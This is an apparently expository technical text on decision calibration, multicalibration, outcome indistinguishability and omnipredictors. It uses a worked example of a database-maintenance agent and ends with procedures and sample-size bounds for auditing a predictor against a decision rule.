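Full calibration guarantees "no regrets", meaning that no other function of the prediction does better. Zero swap regret is a weaker condition. In this example, half of the databases are quiet, a quarter are busy and small, and a quarter are busy and large.

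| Databases | Predicted | Actual | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.9) | Rebuild |
| Busy and small | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.7) | Edit |
| Busy and large | (0.8, 0.3) | (1.0, 0.1) | Edit |

Over the busy databases, predictions and outcomes both average (0.8, 0.4), so the predictor is decision calibrated for this agent. Edits are safe 80% of the time, as predicted, and rebuilding all the busy databases instead would be safe only 40% of the time. But the agent could tell the small databases from the large ones using the prediction alone, and if it rebuilt the small ones and edited the large ones, it would be safe on 85% of the busy databases.

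A longer list of events would detect this. An agent that adds a bonus of 0.4 for rebuilding would rebuild at (0.8, 0.5) and edit at (0.8, 0.3), so its selection events separate small busy databases from large ones. The predictor would fail a test that also required it to be unbiased on those events.

### Older kinds of calibration as special cases

Zhao and colleagues consider a model that assigns probabilities to several classes, exactly one of which is correct. They recover three familiar kinds of calibration from their definition by varying the set of losses.

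| Kind of calibration | Decision problem it serves | What determines the action |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence: when the top probability is s, the top class is right with frequency s | Name a class or say "I don't know". A wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs β, for any β from 0 to 1 | Whether the top probability exceeds 1 − β |
| Classwise (coordinate-wise) | For one class, say "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Abstaining costs 1, and a false yes and a false no each have their own cost | Whether that class's probability is above an upper threshold or below a lower one |
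| Full | Any loss, with any number of actions | The whole prediction vector |

A predictor has the kind of calibration in the left column if and only if its predicted losses are correct for all the problems in the middle column, under all their best responses.

The proof for the first two rows varies the threshold. If a probability is unbiased over all cases above 0.6 and over all cases above 0.7, it is also unbiased over the cases in between. Narrower bands then isolate each value. For full calibration, the proof uses a problem in which the actions are probability vectors and the best response is to report the prediction unchanged, so every prediction vector has its own selection event.

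A builder can use the table to check which decisions a calibration report supports. Good confidence calibration is enough for an agent that either answers or abstains, if all wrong answers are equally bad. It isn't enough for a hospital that uses a classifier of seven skin conditions to decide whether to treat, because leaving a cancer untreated is much worse than treating a harmless mole. When Zhao and colleagues simulated such a hospital with a standard neural network, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss expected from the network's predictions.

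### Reducing the predictor to K values

For an agent with K actions, a decision-calibrated predictor contains a fully calibrated one with at most K values. Zhao and colleagues construct it by replacing each prediction with the average prediction over its selection event:

q(x) = E[p(X) | δ(p(X)) = δ(p(x))],

where X is a random case. For the quiet and busy databases, q is (0.5, 0.9) on the quiet ones and (0.8, 0.4) on all the busy ones.

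There is one average for each action, which is why q has at most K values. The agent also takes the same actions with q as with p, because the regions are convex and the average of predictions that favour editing also favours editing. And q is fully calibrated: each of its values is the average prediction over a selection event, and decision calibration makes that equal to the average outcome. (If two actions had the same average, their events would merge, and the match would survive.)

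Zhao and colleagues state the result for predictors that are decision calibrated for all losses with K actions, but the argument for any one agent needs only that agent's events. A provider can therefore release one detailed predictor to many agents, and each can treat it as fully calibrated for its own purposes. Nobody needs to calculate q, which is used to show that fully calibrating the detailed predictor would add no guarantees for the agent's present rule.

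The reduction doesn't improve any decision. The agent has no better way to use q's predictions, but only because q no longer distinguishes small busy databases from large ones.

### Between coordinate-wise and full calibration

Full calibration implies decision calibration for every rule that uses only the prediction, as the sufficiency proof showed. For coordinate-wise calibration and decision calibration for a single rule, neither implies the other. The predictor for the four types of database is coordinate-wise calibrated but not decision calibrated. The predictor for quiet and busy databases is decision calibrated, but rebuilding is safe in 70% of the cases where it predicts 50%, so it isn't coordinate-wise calibrated.

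Decision calibration for every utility with two or more actions lies between coordinate-wise calibration and full calibration in strength. This class of utilities includes that of an agent that acts when one coordinate of the prediction exceeds a threshold and otherwise takes a fixed payoff. Varying the threshold gives coordinate-wise calibration, by the argument about narrow bands.

If the condition had to hold exactly, it would be equivalent to full calibration, even with only two actions. When a predictor uses finitely many vectors, a straight cut can separate an outermost vector from all the rest. Some two-action agent has that cut as its boundary, so the bias at that vector must be zero. The same argument then applies to an outermost vector among those that remain, and so on until none is left.

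With a small tolerance, however, the two conditions differ greatly. For example, a predictor might output 1,000 equally common vectors, with each coordinate 0.1 too high or too low at random. Its full calibration error is 0.1 in each coordinate. On a selection event that contains half of the vectors, the errors nearly cancel, and the weighted bias is typically about 0.002. Such a predictor can often meet a tolerance of 0.01 on selection events, and no agent with a few actions would lose much by trusting it.

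### Choosing a combination of items

Suppose a maintenance agent decides each night which of 20 databases to migrate. There are about a million possible subsets, and many would come up too rarely to measure bias on them. But if the total gain is the sum of the gains from the individual databases, removing bias on 20 events, one for each database being chosen, is enough to make the predicted total unbiased.

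Let p_i(x) be the predicted gain from migrating database i, y_i the actual gain, and S(x) the subset the agent chooses. Then

E[Σ_{i in S(x)} p_i(x)] = Σ_i E[p_i(x) · 1[i in S(x)]]

E[Σ_{i in S(x)} y_i] = Σ_i E[y_i · 1[i in S(x)]].

The right-hand sides are equal if one condition holds for each database i: p_i is unbiased over all the nights on which the agent migrates database i, whatever other databases it migrates on those nights.

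We can compare the agent's choices with a fixed subset T by adding an event that contains every night. If the predictions are also unbiased over all nights, the predicted total for T is right on average. The agent chose the permitted subset with the highest predicted total each night, so its average gain is at least T's. With d items, d + 1 events are therefore enough to compare the agent with up to 2^d fixed subsets. Noarov and colleagues prove this for sequences of decisions and apply it to routes through a road network, where the items are roads. They also extend it to chosen subsequences, such as rainy days on which the route includes a toll road, by adding events for the overlaps between those days and the item events.

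This is a weaker guarantee than zero swap regret. Suppose the predicted gain from migrating database 1 is 1 every time the agent chooses it. On half of those nights, the agent migrates it alone and the gain is −1. On the other half, it also migrates database 2, and the gain from database 1 is 3. The prediction is unbiased on the event that the agent migrates database 1, but the agent would do better to migrate nothing on the nights it chooses database 1 alone. Guaranteeing zero swap regret would require unbiased predictions on a separate event for each subset of databases the agent could choose.

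The argument also assumes that gains add up. A rule may forbid some combinations, since that only limits which subsets the agent can choose. But if two migrations interfere, their combined gain differs from the sum of their separate gains, and the predictor needs an extra coordinate for the pair.

Some agents decide how much of each item to take, such as an investor who divides money among d assets and whose payoff is the sum of each share times the asset's return. In *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2024) sort the cases into bands of width w by the share each asset receives. They require the predictions to have a weighted bias of at most α on each of the d/w resulting events. Narrowing the bands makes the shares within each band more similar, but it also creates more events on which biases can add up. If returns never exceed M in size,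 the best choice of w leaves a gap of at most 2d√(αM) between the predicted and actual payoff. With ten assets, M = 1 and α = 0.0001, there are 1,000 events and the gap can be as large as 0.2, which is a lot for an investor whose payoff can't exceed 1.

### Choosing among several models

Selection can also happen between models. Suppose an investor has several models of asset returns. Each model recommends a portfolio and predicts its payoff, and each day the investor follows the model that predicts the highest payoff. Even if every model is right on average about its own portfolio, the prediction of the model the investor follows is subject to the winner's curse.

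Globus-Harris and colleagues account for the selection by including in the events which model makes the highest prediction. Each model has to be unbiased for each band of shares within the cases where its prediction is the highest. The predicted payoff is then right on average even after the selection. Up to the error terms, the investor receives the average of the highest predicted payoffs, which is at least what the best single model would have earned. This comparison is with the corrected models, and the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement on the originals.

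In four experiments on synthetic data, the combined policy beat the best of the original models. It reached the best possible payoff in three of them and came very close in the fourth. Choosing between models seems to have contributed little by the end, because after the early corrections the models led to nearly the same portfolios.

A second method needs only the recommendations of the existing policies. It keeps one predictor and makes it unbiased on the events of its own policy and of every policy in the collection. The predicted values of all these policies are then correct on average, so choosing the portfolio with the highest predicted value does at least as well as following any policy in the collection, up to error. Similarly, a builder can make sure that a new agent is no worse than the rule it replaces by adding the old rule's events to the list. In the experiments, this method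 was faster but usually earned less, and in one of the four it only marginally improved on the best original model.

### Accuracy and single cases

Decision calibration guarantees averages over selection events, so it doesn't make any single prediction reliable. For example, the owner of a small, busy database sees a predicted safety of 0.8 for editing in place, but the actual figure for such databases is 0.6. Zhao and colleagues describe their guarantee as one that the maker of a predictor gives to a hospital, which treats many patients. The hospital can't give the same guarantee to each patient.

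Decision calibration also does not require accuracy. The constant forecast (0.7, 0.6) satisfies it for every rule, so a provider can release a decision-calibrated forecast that serves its own interests over the agent's. A more informative predictor would make the agent safer, but a vendor who earns a fee for each in-place edit would prefer to release the constant forecast because it leads the agent to edit every database.

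Tang and colleagues study providers in this position, such as a government agency whose forecasts influence what farmers plant. Their algorithm searches a set of predictors for a decision-calibrated one, possibly randomized, that leads recipients to act as the provider prefers. Recipients who follow this predictor's predictions have little swap regret, but they may be worse off than if the provider had released everything it knew.

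## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability for rules that use more than the prediction

Decision calibration, as described so far, covers agents that look only at the prediction, but most agents also look at the case. Suppose a fifth of the databases belong to live systems, which people are using while the agent works. Editing in place is safe 60% of the time on those and 97.5% of the time on the rest. The predictor gives editing a 0.90 probability of being safe in every case, which is right on average, since 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.90. Because its forecast is constant and matches the average, the predictor is calibrated, and it is also decision calibrated for every rule that uses only the prediction.

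Now suppose the agent's owner tells it to do the urgent jobs first. The urgent jobs are the ones on live systems, and the agent has no time for any others. The predicted safety of its edits is 0.90, but only 60% of them are safe. If half of its edits were on live systems, about 79% of all its edits would be safe.

The agent may also take the wrong action, as with the constant forecast for quiet and busy databases. If rebuilding is safe 80% of the time on both kinds of database and the predictor gets this right, the agent edits every database, which is safe 90% of the time. Rebuilding the live databases and editing the others would be safe 94% of the time.

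### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration comes from work on discrimination. A predictor of disease risk might be calibrated over all patients and badly wrong about the few with a certain medical history. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2018) that a predictor should be calibrated within every group in a stated family, where the groups may overlap:

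E[y | p(x) = v, x in S] = v for every group S in the family and every value v.

They showed that such a predictor exists for any family of large groups, up to a small error, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition from the same work. It compares only the averages over each group:

E[y | x in S] = E[p(x) | x in S].

The constant prediction of 0.90 fails both conditions on the live databases. The next predictor fails only one of them.

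| Databases | Share of all cases | Predicted safety of editing | Actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 10% | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Live | 10% | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Other | 40% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Other | 40% | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Predictions and outcomes both average 0.6 on the live databases and on the others, so the predictor is multiaccurate for these two groups. It is also calibrated overall, because the errors on the two groups cancel at each prediction value. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls this combination calibrated multiaccuracy. But an agent that edits live databases when the prediction is 0.7 is safe only half the time. Multicalibration on the two groups would rule this out.

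The choice of groups matters more than their number. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, point out that a constant forecast is still approximately multicalibrated on a very large number of randomly chosen groups. A builder could check the prediction of 0.90 on a thousand groups defined by the spelling of the database's name and find nothing wrong. Calibration on "live" databases and on "large" ones also doesn't guarantee calibration on databases that are both, unless the builder adds that group.

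The same paper allows any real-valued weight h(x) in place of group membership, and requires E[h(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v] = 0 for each h in a class H. If scaling or shifting a function in H always gives another function in H, this condition holds exactly when, for every v, no function in H has a lower squared error than v on the cases where p(x) = v. In the live-system example, all the cases have the prediction 0.90. A function that outputs 0.60 for live databases and 0.975 for the rest lowers the average squared error by 0.0225, so an ordinary regression fitted to these cases would reveal the missing feature. Globus-Harris and colleagues also show that multicalibration makes a predictor the best possible function of the features exactly when, in every set of cases where the true probability varies, some function in H has a lower squared error than the best constant.

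### From a decision rule to group functions

A builder who knows the agent's rule can read the groups off it. Let r(x, v) be the action the agent takes in a case with features x and prediction v. For each action a, define the group function

g_a(x, v) = 1 if r(x, v) = a, and 0 otherwise.

For example, an agent might require a predicted safety of 0.8 to edit a live database and 0.5 to edit any other, and hand the remaining jobs to a person. Its group function for editing is 1 on live databases with p_A(x) ≥ 0.8 and on other databases with p_A(x) ≥ 0.5. The condition on the predictor is

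E[g_a(x, p(x)) · (y_j − p_j(x))] = 0 for every action a and every coordinate j.

This is decision calibration with events that depend on the features as well as the prediction. The earlier proof that the agent gets the value predicted for each action applies unchanged, because it used only the facts that utilities are linear and predictions are unbiased on each event. If the agent chooses at random, g_a(x, v) is the probability that it takes action a.

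A builder who doesn't know the rule can use multicalibration instead. Suppose the prediction is a single probability and the groups are "live" and "not live". A rule that reads only the live flag and the prediction takes the same action in all cases that share both. Each of its selection events therefore consists of whole batches of such cases, and multicalibration makes the prediction match the outcome frequency in every batch. One guarantee covers all rules of this kind, but it requires many more conditions than any single rule needs. When the rule compares several predictions, the cases in a batch have to share the whole prediction vector, and the number of batches grows as fast as it does for full calibration. Using the rule's own group functions is then usually the only practical choice.

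### Groups that depend on the prediction

The group "live with a predicted safety of at least 0.8" is harder to deal with than the fixed group "live", because its members can change when the builder changes the predictor.

Suppose the builder finds that predictions in the second group are 0.3 too high and lowers them from 0.90 to 0.60. The group is now empty, so it has no bias left. But its former members have joined the live databases with predictions below 0.8, where the agent hands the job to a person, and nobody has yet measured the bias in that enlarged group. In a fixed group, the same shift would have removed the bias, and only a later correction to some of the same cases could bring it back. When groups depend on the prediction, the builder has to recompute the membership and remeasure the bias after every correction.

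A rule that uses an older predictor's output counts as fixed, because once that predictor is frozen, its output is another feature of the case, like the number of users.

### Features that only the decision maker has

The builder can't correct for a feature the predictor never receives. A doctor using a risk score has noticed the patient's mood, and an engineer working with the database agent may know which systems are live even though no record shows it.

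*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies two parties who see different features of the same case and take turns announcing predictions, without ever exchanging the features themselves. Each party's predictions must be accurate even among the cases where the other has just announced a particular value. In the live-system example, the engineer would announce 0.60 for a live database and 0.975 for any other. Among the cases where she has announced 0.60, a prediction of 0.90 is too high, so the predictor has to lower it.

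Collina and colleagues prove that the final predictions are at least as accurate as the best model in a class that uses the pooled features, provided that whenever a pooled model beats a constant forecast, some model available to one party alone does too. This condition fails if, for example, each party sees one random bit and the outcome is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Both parties then announce 0.5 and agree at once, although the two bits together determine the outcome.

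### Real and simulated outcomes

There is another way to state all these conditions. Take a case x and draw an artificial outcome ỹ from the predictor, so that ỹ is 1 with probability p(x). If the predictor were perfect, nobody could tell a set of cases with artificial outcomes from a set with real ones. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn this into a definition. A tester is a program that receives a case with one outcome, real or artificial, and accepts or rejects it. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of testers, with tolerance ε, if

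|Pr[A accepts (x, y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, ỹ)]| ≤ ε for every tester A in the class.

Suppose a tester accepts when the database is live and the edit was safe. For the predictor that always outputs 0.90, it accepts 0.2 × 0.60 = 12% of cases with real outcomes and 0.2 × 0.90 = 18% with artificial ones. The difference of 0.06 is the share of live databases, 0.2, times the bias on them, 0.3. If only 1% of databases were live, the same bias would produce a difference of 0.003, so detecting it on small groups requires a small tolerance.

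Dwork and colleagues offer outcome indistinguishability as an account of what a probability for a single case could mean. A patient either survives five years or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the case to count frequencies. But a predictor may still give a model of outcomes that no tester in the class can refute from the observed outcomes.

Such a model can be far from the truth. Suppose every outcome is settled in advance, half 1 and half 0, and no efficient program can work out which is which. Then a prediction of 0.5 for every case passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that one can read their results as a way to learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient test can detect. An agent with more computing power than the testers, or with a feature they lack, could still end up choosing the cases whose outcome is 0.

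### Four levels of access

The difficulty of the tests depends on what the tester can see of the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival.

| Level | What the tester gets besides the case and outcome | Equivalent notion | Example of a selection event it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | All live databases |
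| Sample access | The prediction for this case | Multicalibration | Live databases with a predicted safety of at least 0.8 |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any other cases it asks about | None | Databases whose predicted safety would fall by 0.2 with ten more users |
| Code access | The predictor's program | None | Databases that a search of the program marks as likely errors |

The equivalence with multiaccuracy works in both directions. A group S gives a tester that accepts when the case is in S and the outcome is 1. A tester gives two groups, the cases it would accept if the outcome were 1 and the cases it would accept if the outcome were 0. If the predictor has no bias on either group, the tester accepts real and artificial outcomes equally often. For multicalibration, the same argument applies to groups that share a prediction value. Gopalan and Hu express ordinary calibration in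 the same terms, showing that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs (p(x), y) and (p(x), ỹ) have the same distribution.

Oracle access matters for agents that compare predictions for several alternatives. Suppose an agent gets a prediction for each of 100 versions of a migration script on a given database and runs the version with the highest prediction. Let a case be a database together with a randomly chosen version. Whether the agent would run that version depends on the predictions for the other 99, so only a tester with oracle access can check the selection event. The event contains 1% of cases, so an overestimate of 0.3 on it changes the tester's acceptance rate by only 0.003.

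At the lower two levels, the predictor needs to be only moderately larger than the testers, but at the upper two it may need to be much larger. At the oracle level, a tester can query the predictor on cases where it correctly solves a fairly hard problem, use the answers to check a harder problem on other cases, and repeat this with still harder problems. Dwork and colleagues show that, under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem on networks, this can force the predictor to be almost as complex as the process that produces the outcomes, even though every tester is fast. They argue from this difference between the levels that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should be able to query the program, not just see its past predictions.

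### An agent that searches for the predictor's errors

An agent that has a copy of the predictor, or was trained to achieve high predicted safety, may find the cases where the predictor is too optimistic and act on those. Code access is the level that covers such an agent. If the agent's search is a program in the class of testers, the bias on the cases it selects, multiplied by their share of all cases, is at most ε.

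The protection weakens as the agent becomes more selective. With ε = 0.01, an agent that acts on a fifth of cases faces an average overestimate of at most 0.05. An agent that acts on 1% of cases could face an average overestimate of 1, so it has no guarantee. The agent that gave everyone the full dose of a treatment went wrong in this way. The cases must also come from the distribution on which the testers failed. An agent that writes a strange new script because the predictor rates it highly has left that distribution.

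In the standard construction, the predictor is always somewhat larger than the testers it can withstand, which would be a problem if the agent is a much bigger program than the predictor. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that a predictor can withstand testers much larger than itself. Here a case is a string of n random bits, and a program's size is the number of logic gates it needs. For any yes-or-no function that determines the outcomes, there is some size s, bounded by a power of n that does not depend on the function, and a predictor of size at most s that withstands every tester of size up to s^100, with a tolerance of 0.1.

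This works because the predictor can be corrected only a limited number of times. If some tester of size s^100 beats it, the builder can use that tester to correct it, which reduces the average squared distance from the truth by about ε², here 0.01. That distance is at most 1 to begin with, so after roughly 100 corrections no tester of the permitted size succeeds. Each correction makes the predictor enormously larger, so its final size depends on the outcomes, whereas earlier impossibility results fixed the size first and then chose outcomes to defeat the predictor.

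Dwork and Tankala note that the result was already implicit in the construction for code access, because a tester that reads the predictor's program has to be larger than the program. They have since used the result in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* to work out which properties of an unknown function can be tested efficiently from a few examples.

No one could build a predictor from this theorem, because the size s may be as large as n to the power 10^300 and the theorem doesn't specify which s will work. A tolerance of 0.1 would also allow the live-system error, where the tester's acceptance rates differ by only 0.06. But the theorem does remove one reason for pessimism, which is that an agent much larger than the predictor must always be able to find errors in it.

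### Decision outcome indistinguishability

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues build their tests from the agent's own payoffs. A predictor satisfies decision outcome indistinguishability for a class of utilities if

E[u(δ(p(x)), y)] = E[u(δ(p(x)), ỹ)] for every u in the class, where δ is the best response for u.

The artificial outcomes have mean p(x), so when utilities are linear, the right side is the value the agent would calculate from the predictions. The condition is the "no surprises" requirement applied to the agent's total. For a single yes-or-no outcome, calibration implies this condition.

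This condition is weaker than requiring no bias on each selection event, because errors on different actions can cancel, as they can in Zhao and colleagues' definition for a single utility. Suppose an agent edits half of its databases and rebuilds the other half, with a predicted safety of 0.9 for the edits and 0.7 for the rebuilds. If the edits are actually safe 70% of the time and the rebuilds 90%, the predictor still meets the condition.

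Adding a second utility to the class can expose the error. An agent that gets 0.8 for handing a job to a person would edit the first half of the databases and hand over the second half. It expects an average of 0.85 and gets 0.75. A builder who relies on decision outcome indistinguishability should therefore include utilities like this one, even if no present agent has them, or measure the bias for each action directly.

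### One predictor for many agents

Decision outcome indistinguishability doesn't compare the agent with anyone else. For that, the builder needs a list of competing rules c(x), which may use any features of the case. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues add a condition called hypothesis outcome indistinguishability, which requires each competitor's average utility to be the same with real and artificial outcomes. The comparison then takes one line:

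E[u(δ(p(x)), y)] = E[u(δ(p(x)), ỹ)] ≥ E[u(c(x), ỹ)] = E[u(c(x), y)].

The first equality is decision outcome indistinguishability, and the last is the condition on competitors. The inequality holds because no rule can beat the best response to the predictions when outcomes are drawn from the predicted probabilities. If the two equalities hold only up to errors β and γ, the agent falls short of the competitor by at most β + γ.

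A predictor with this property for every utility in a class is an omnipredictor, a term from *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021). Such a predictor is useful because its builder doesn't need to know the utilities in advance. For example, the harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on whether a patient wants to take a walk or go to work in a nursing home, and a hospital may adopt treatments that nobody had thought of when the predictor was trained. Each user applies the best response for their own utility, without further data, and does at least as well as the best competing rule on the list for that utility.

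Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues obtained omnipredictors from multicalibration. A predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of functions competes with all of them, and with their linear combinations, for every convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly. They also found that this guarantee can fail for losses that aren't convex, and for competitors that act when a function in the class exceeds a threshold.

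A weaker condition is enough when the agent has only a few actions, because a competitor is then fully described by the groups of cases in which it takes each one. For a single yes-or-no outcome, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues show that calibration plus multiaccuracy on those groups is enough for any bounded loss, convex or not. The constant prediction of 0.90 is calibrated but not multiaccurate on live databases, so it gives no guarantee against a competitor that rebuilds those and edits the rest.

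Omniprediction guarantees only low regret, and the predictions may still be badly off. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that an omnipredictor's average prediction can differ from the average outcome by at least 0.25. Suppose that editing is always safe on half of the databases and never on the other half, and that no competing rule can tell the halves apart. A constant prediction of 0.5 is then an omnipredictor. Moving any prediction closer to the truth can't make the best response worse, so a predictor that outputs 1 on the safe half and 0.5 on the unsafe half is also an omnipredictor. Its predictions average 0.75. An agent that gets 0.4 for handing over a job would edit every database. It would have no regret, because no competing rule does better, but it would expect to be safe 75% of the time and would be safe only 50% of the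 time.

Loss outcome indistinguishability requires only that the difference between the competitor's utility and the agent's be the same with real and artificial outcomes. It implies omniprediction, but Casacuberta and colleagues show that it is hardly weaker than the two separate conditions. Suppose the list of competitors includes one that always hands the job to a person for a fixed payoff, whatever the outcome. The condition on the difference then becomes a condition on the agent's own utility, which is decision outcome indistinguishability. The condition on every other competitor follows, with twice the tolerance.

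### Matchings and old exceptions

*Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to an agent that pairs items, such as jobs with machines, using each item in at most one pair. The value of each possible pair is unknown, so the agent uses a predictor's estimates and chooses the set of pairs with the highest predicted total value.

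They first show that an unbiased predictor can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose one action is always worth 1 and another is always worth 10. The predictor is right about the first. For the second, it predicts 100 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 10. An agent that best responds to these predictions takes the first action 90% of the time and earns 1.9 on average. It would earn 10 if it ignored the predictions and always took the second action.

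When engineers notice such mistakes in a working system, they tend to add exceptions, such as "never edit a live database". These accumulate, and some become harmful when conditions change. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues propose correcting the predictor so that the plain best response does as well as any rule on a list of alternatives, including rules with exceptions. The alternatives use the original predictor, while the new agent uses the corrected one, q.

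Let M_c(x) be the set of pairs that alternative c would choose and M*(x) the set with the highest total under q. The corrected predictor must satisfy one condition for each alternative and one for the new agent: over the pairs chosen, the total error must average at most ε/2 in size. Then

E[total actual value of M_c(x)] ≤ E[total of q over M_c(x)] + ε/2

≤ E[total of q over M*(x)] + ε/2

≤ E[total actual value of M*(x)] + ε.

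The middle step holds because M*(x) has the highest total under q. The original predictor is frozen, so M_c(x) gives a fixed group of pairs in each case, while M*(x) changes whenever the builder corrects q.

These conditions concern totals, so an overestimate for one pair may offset an underestimate for another. Using totals keeps the number of conditions to one more than the number of alternatives, but the new agent can't rely on the predicted value of any particular pair. The theorem holds for any original predictor and extends to other problems in which the agent maximizes a sum under known constraints.

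A simpler approach is to test every alternative on data and keep the best one. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues concede that this takes fewer samples, but argue that their method also makes the predictor more accurate and lets engineers run one standard algorithm everywhere and delete the exceptions.

### Which guarantee for which rule

The table assumes linear utilities and lists, for each kind of rule, the weakest sufficient guarantee among those discussed so far. In most rows, the aim is for each action to deliver, on average, the value predicted for it. The aims in the last two rows are more modest.

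| Rule or aim | Weakest guarantee that suffices |
|---|---|
| The rule reads features of the case and ignores the prediction | Multiaccuracy on the rule's selection events |
| The rule compares one prediction with a known threshold | No bias in that prediction above the threshold or below it |
| The rule compares several predictions and reads nothing else | Decision calibration for that rule |
| The rule reads predictions and features, and the builder knows the rule | No bias on the rule's group functions, one for each action |
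| The rule reads one prediction and some listed features, and the builder doesn't know the rule | Multicalibration on every combination of those features |
| The rule reads several predictions and some listed features, and the builder doesn't know the rule | Full calibration within every combination of those features |
| The agent asks for predictions about other cases before it acts | Oracle-access outcome indistinguishability, for testers that include the rule's events |
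| The agent searches the predictor's program for errors | Code-access outcome indistinguishability, for testers that include the search |
| Only the agent's total value has to match the prediction | Decision outcome indistinguishability for the agent's utility |
| The best response has to do as well as a list of competing rules | Omniprediction, which a builder can get from decision outcome indistinguishability and multiaccuracy on the competitors' selection events |

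## Testing a predictor against a decision rule

An auditor checks whether a predictor meets its chosen guarantee by searching data for a selection event or group on which the predictor is biased. If she knows the decision rule, she can list its selection events and measure the bias on each. Her task is harder if she knows only a class of possible rules, and harder still if she doesn't know who will use the predictions.

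### Auditing one known rule

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the predictor and the rule, including how the rule breaks ties.
2. Collect cases that played no part in building the predictor, from the same source as the cases the agent will meet.
3. Run the rule on every case and sort the cases by the action it takes.
4. For each action, calculate the mean prediction and the mean outcome of every coordinate.
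5. Report the difference between the two means, with an interval for each.

Suppose the auditor tests the predictor on 1,000 fresh databases of each of the four types, and the outcomes happen to match the long-run frequencies. The intervals below have a combined error probability of at most 5%.

| Action taken | Cases | Coordinate | Mean prediction | Mean outcome | Bias | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
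| Edit | 3,000 | Edit | 0.53 | 0.47 | +0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Edit | 3,000 | Rebuild | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| Rebuild | 1,000 | Edit | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.25 to −0.15 |
| Rebuild | 1,000 | Rebuild | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

None of the intervals contains zero, so the predictor fails on every row. A coordinate-wise check on the same 4,000 cases would have found no failure. The mean outcomes also show that the agent should have rebuilt the databases it edited, because rebuilding would have been safe more often.

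Checking the two middle rows requires outcomes that the agent's logs don't contain, because the agent sees only the result of the action it took. The auditor can try both actions on copies of a database. A hospital can't try both treatments on the same patient from the same starting condition, so its logs are usually enough to check only the first and last rows. Those checks show whether each action delivers its predicted value, but not whether another action would have been better.

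### How many cases the audit needs

Hoeffding's bound gives a safe sample size. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean misses its expected value by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The mean prediction needs no such allowance, because the auditor can average predictions over as many cases without outcomes as she likes. If she makes K comparisons and accepts a total error probability of δ, each comparison may fail with probability δ/K, which gives

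n = ln(2K/δ) / (2t²).

With ten actions, one coordinate for each, t = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs ln(400)/0.0008, or about 7,500, cases per action. If the agent takes one of the actions only 1% of the time, she has to go through about 750,000 cases to find 7,500 in which it takes that action. But the rule's choice depends on the features and the prediction, so she can sort the cases by action first and then obtain outcomes for just 7,500 per action, or 75,000 in all.

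Checking all ten coordinates on each of the ten events makes 100 comparisons, but raises the number of cases needed per action only from about 7,500 to about 10,400. Precision has a larger effect, since halving t quadruples n. Hoeffding's bound allows for the noisiest possible outcomes, so fewer cases may be enough. If edits are safe about 90% of the time, an ordinary interval based on the observed spread needs roughly 1,800 cases instead of 7,500.

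The tolerance t is the half-width of the interval, not the largest bias the audit allows. A measured bias of 0.01 with t = 0.02 is compatible with a true bias of zero and with one of 0.03. An auditor who must show that the bias is below 0.02 therefore needs a narrower interval. If she cares only about the average over all decisions, she can multiply each bias by the frequency of its action. An action taken 1% of the time then contributes at most 0.01, however wrong its predictions are. That small contribution does not justify leaving a rare action out of the audit if the action could do serious harm, as deleting a database could.

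### Searching a class of rules

A provider with many users may know only that they all best respond and that their utilities are linear. The audit then has to look for the utility whose selection events show the most bias. With two actions and no constant terms, each utility divides the prediction vectors by a flat cut through the origin. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, show that the decision calibration error is then the largest value, over all directions r, of

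‖E[(y − p(x)) · 1[r·p(x) > 0]]‖ + ‖E[(y − p(x)) · 1[r·p(x) ≤ 0]]‖.

Each term is the length of the weighted bias vector on one side of the cut. The length appears because the search covers every utility whose weight vectors have length at most 1, and the most damaging weights point in the direction of the bias. For the four types of database, the only useful cuts separate the quiet types or the busy types from the rest, and both give an error of about 0.14.

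With two coordinates, the auditor can try every cut by rotating a line past the cases one at a time. In higher dimensions there are too many cuts to try. For example, a cut can divide 1,000 cases with ten coordinates in more than 10^21 ways. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) cites proofs that this kind of search becomes intractable as the number of classes grows, even for two actions, and a result by Zhao and colleagues that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. So a moderate sample can be enough to measure the bias accurately on all cuts at once, even though no known method can reliably find the worst cut.

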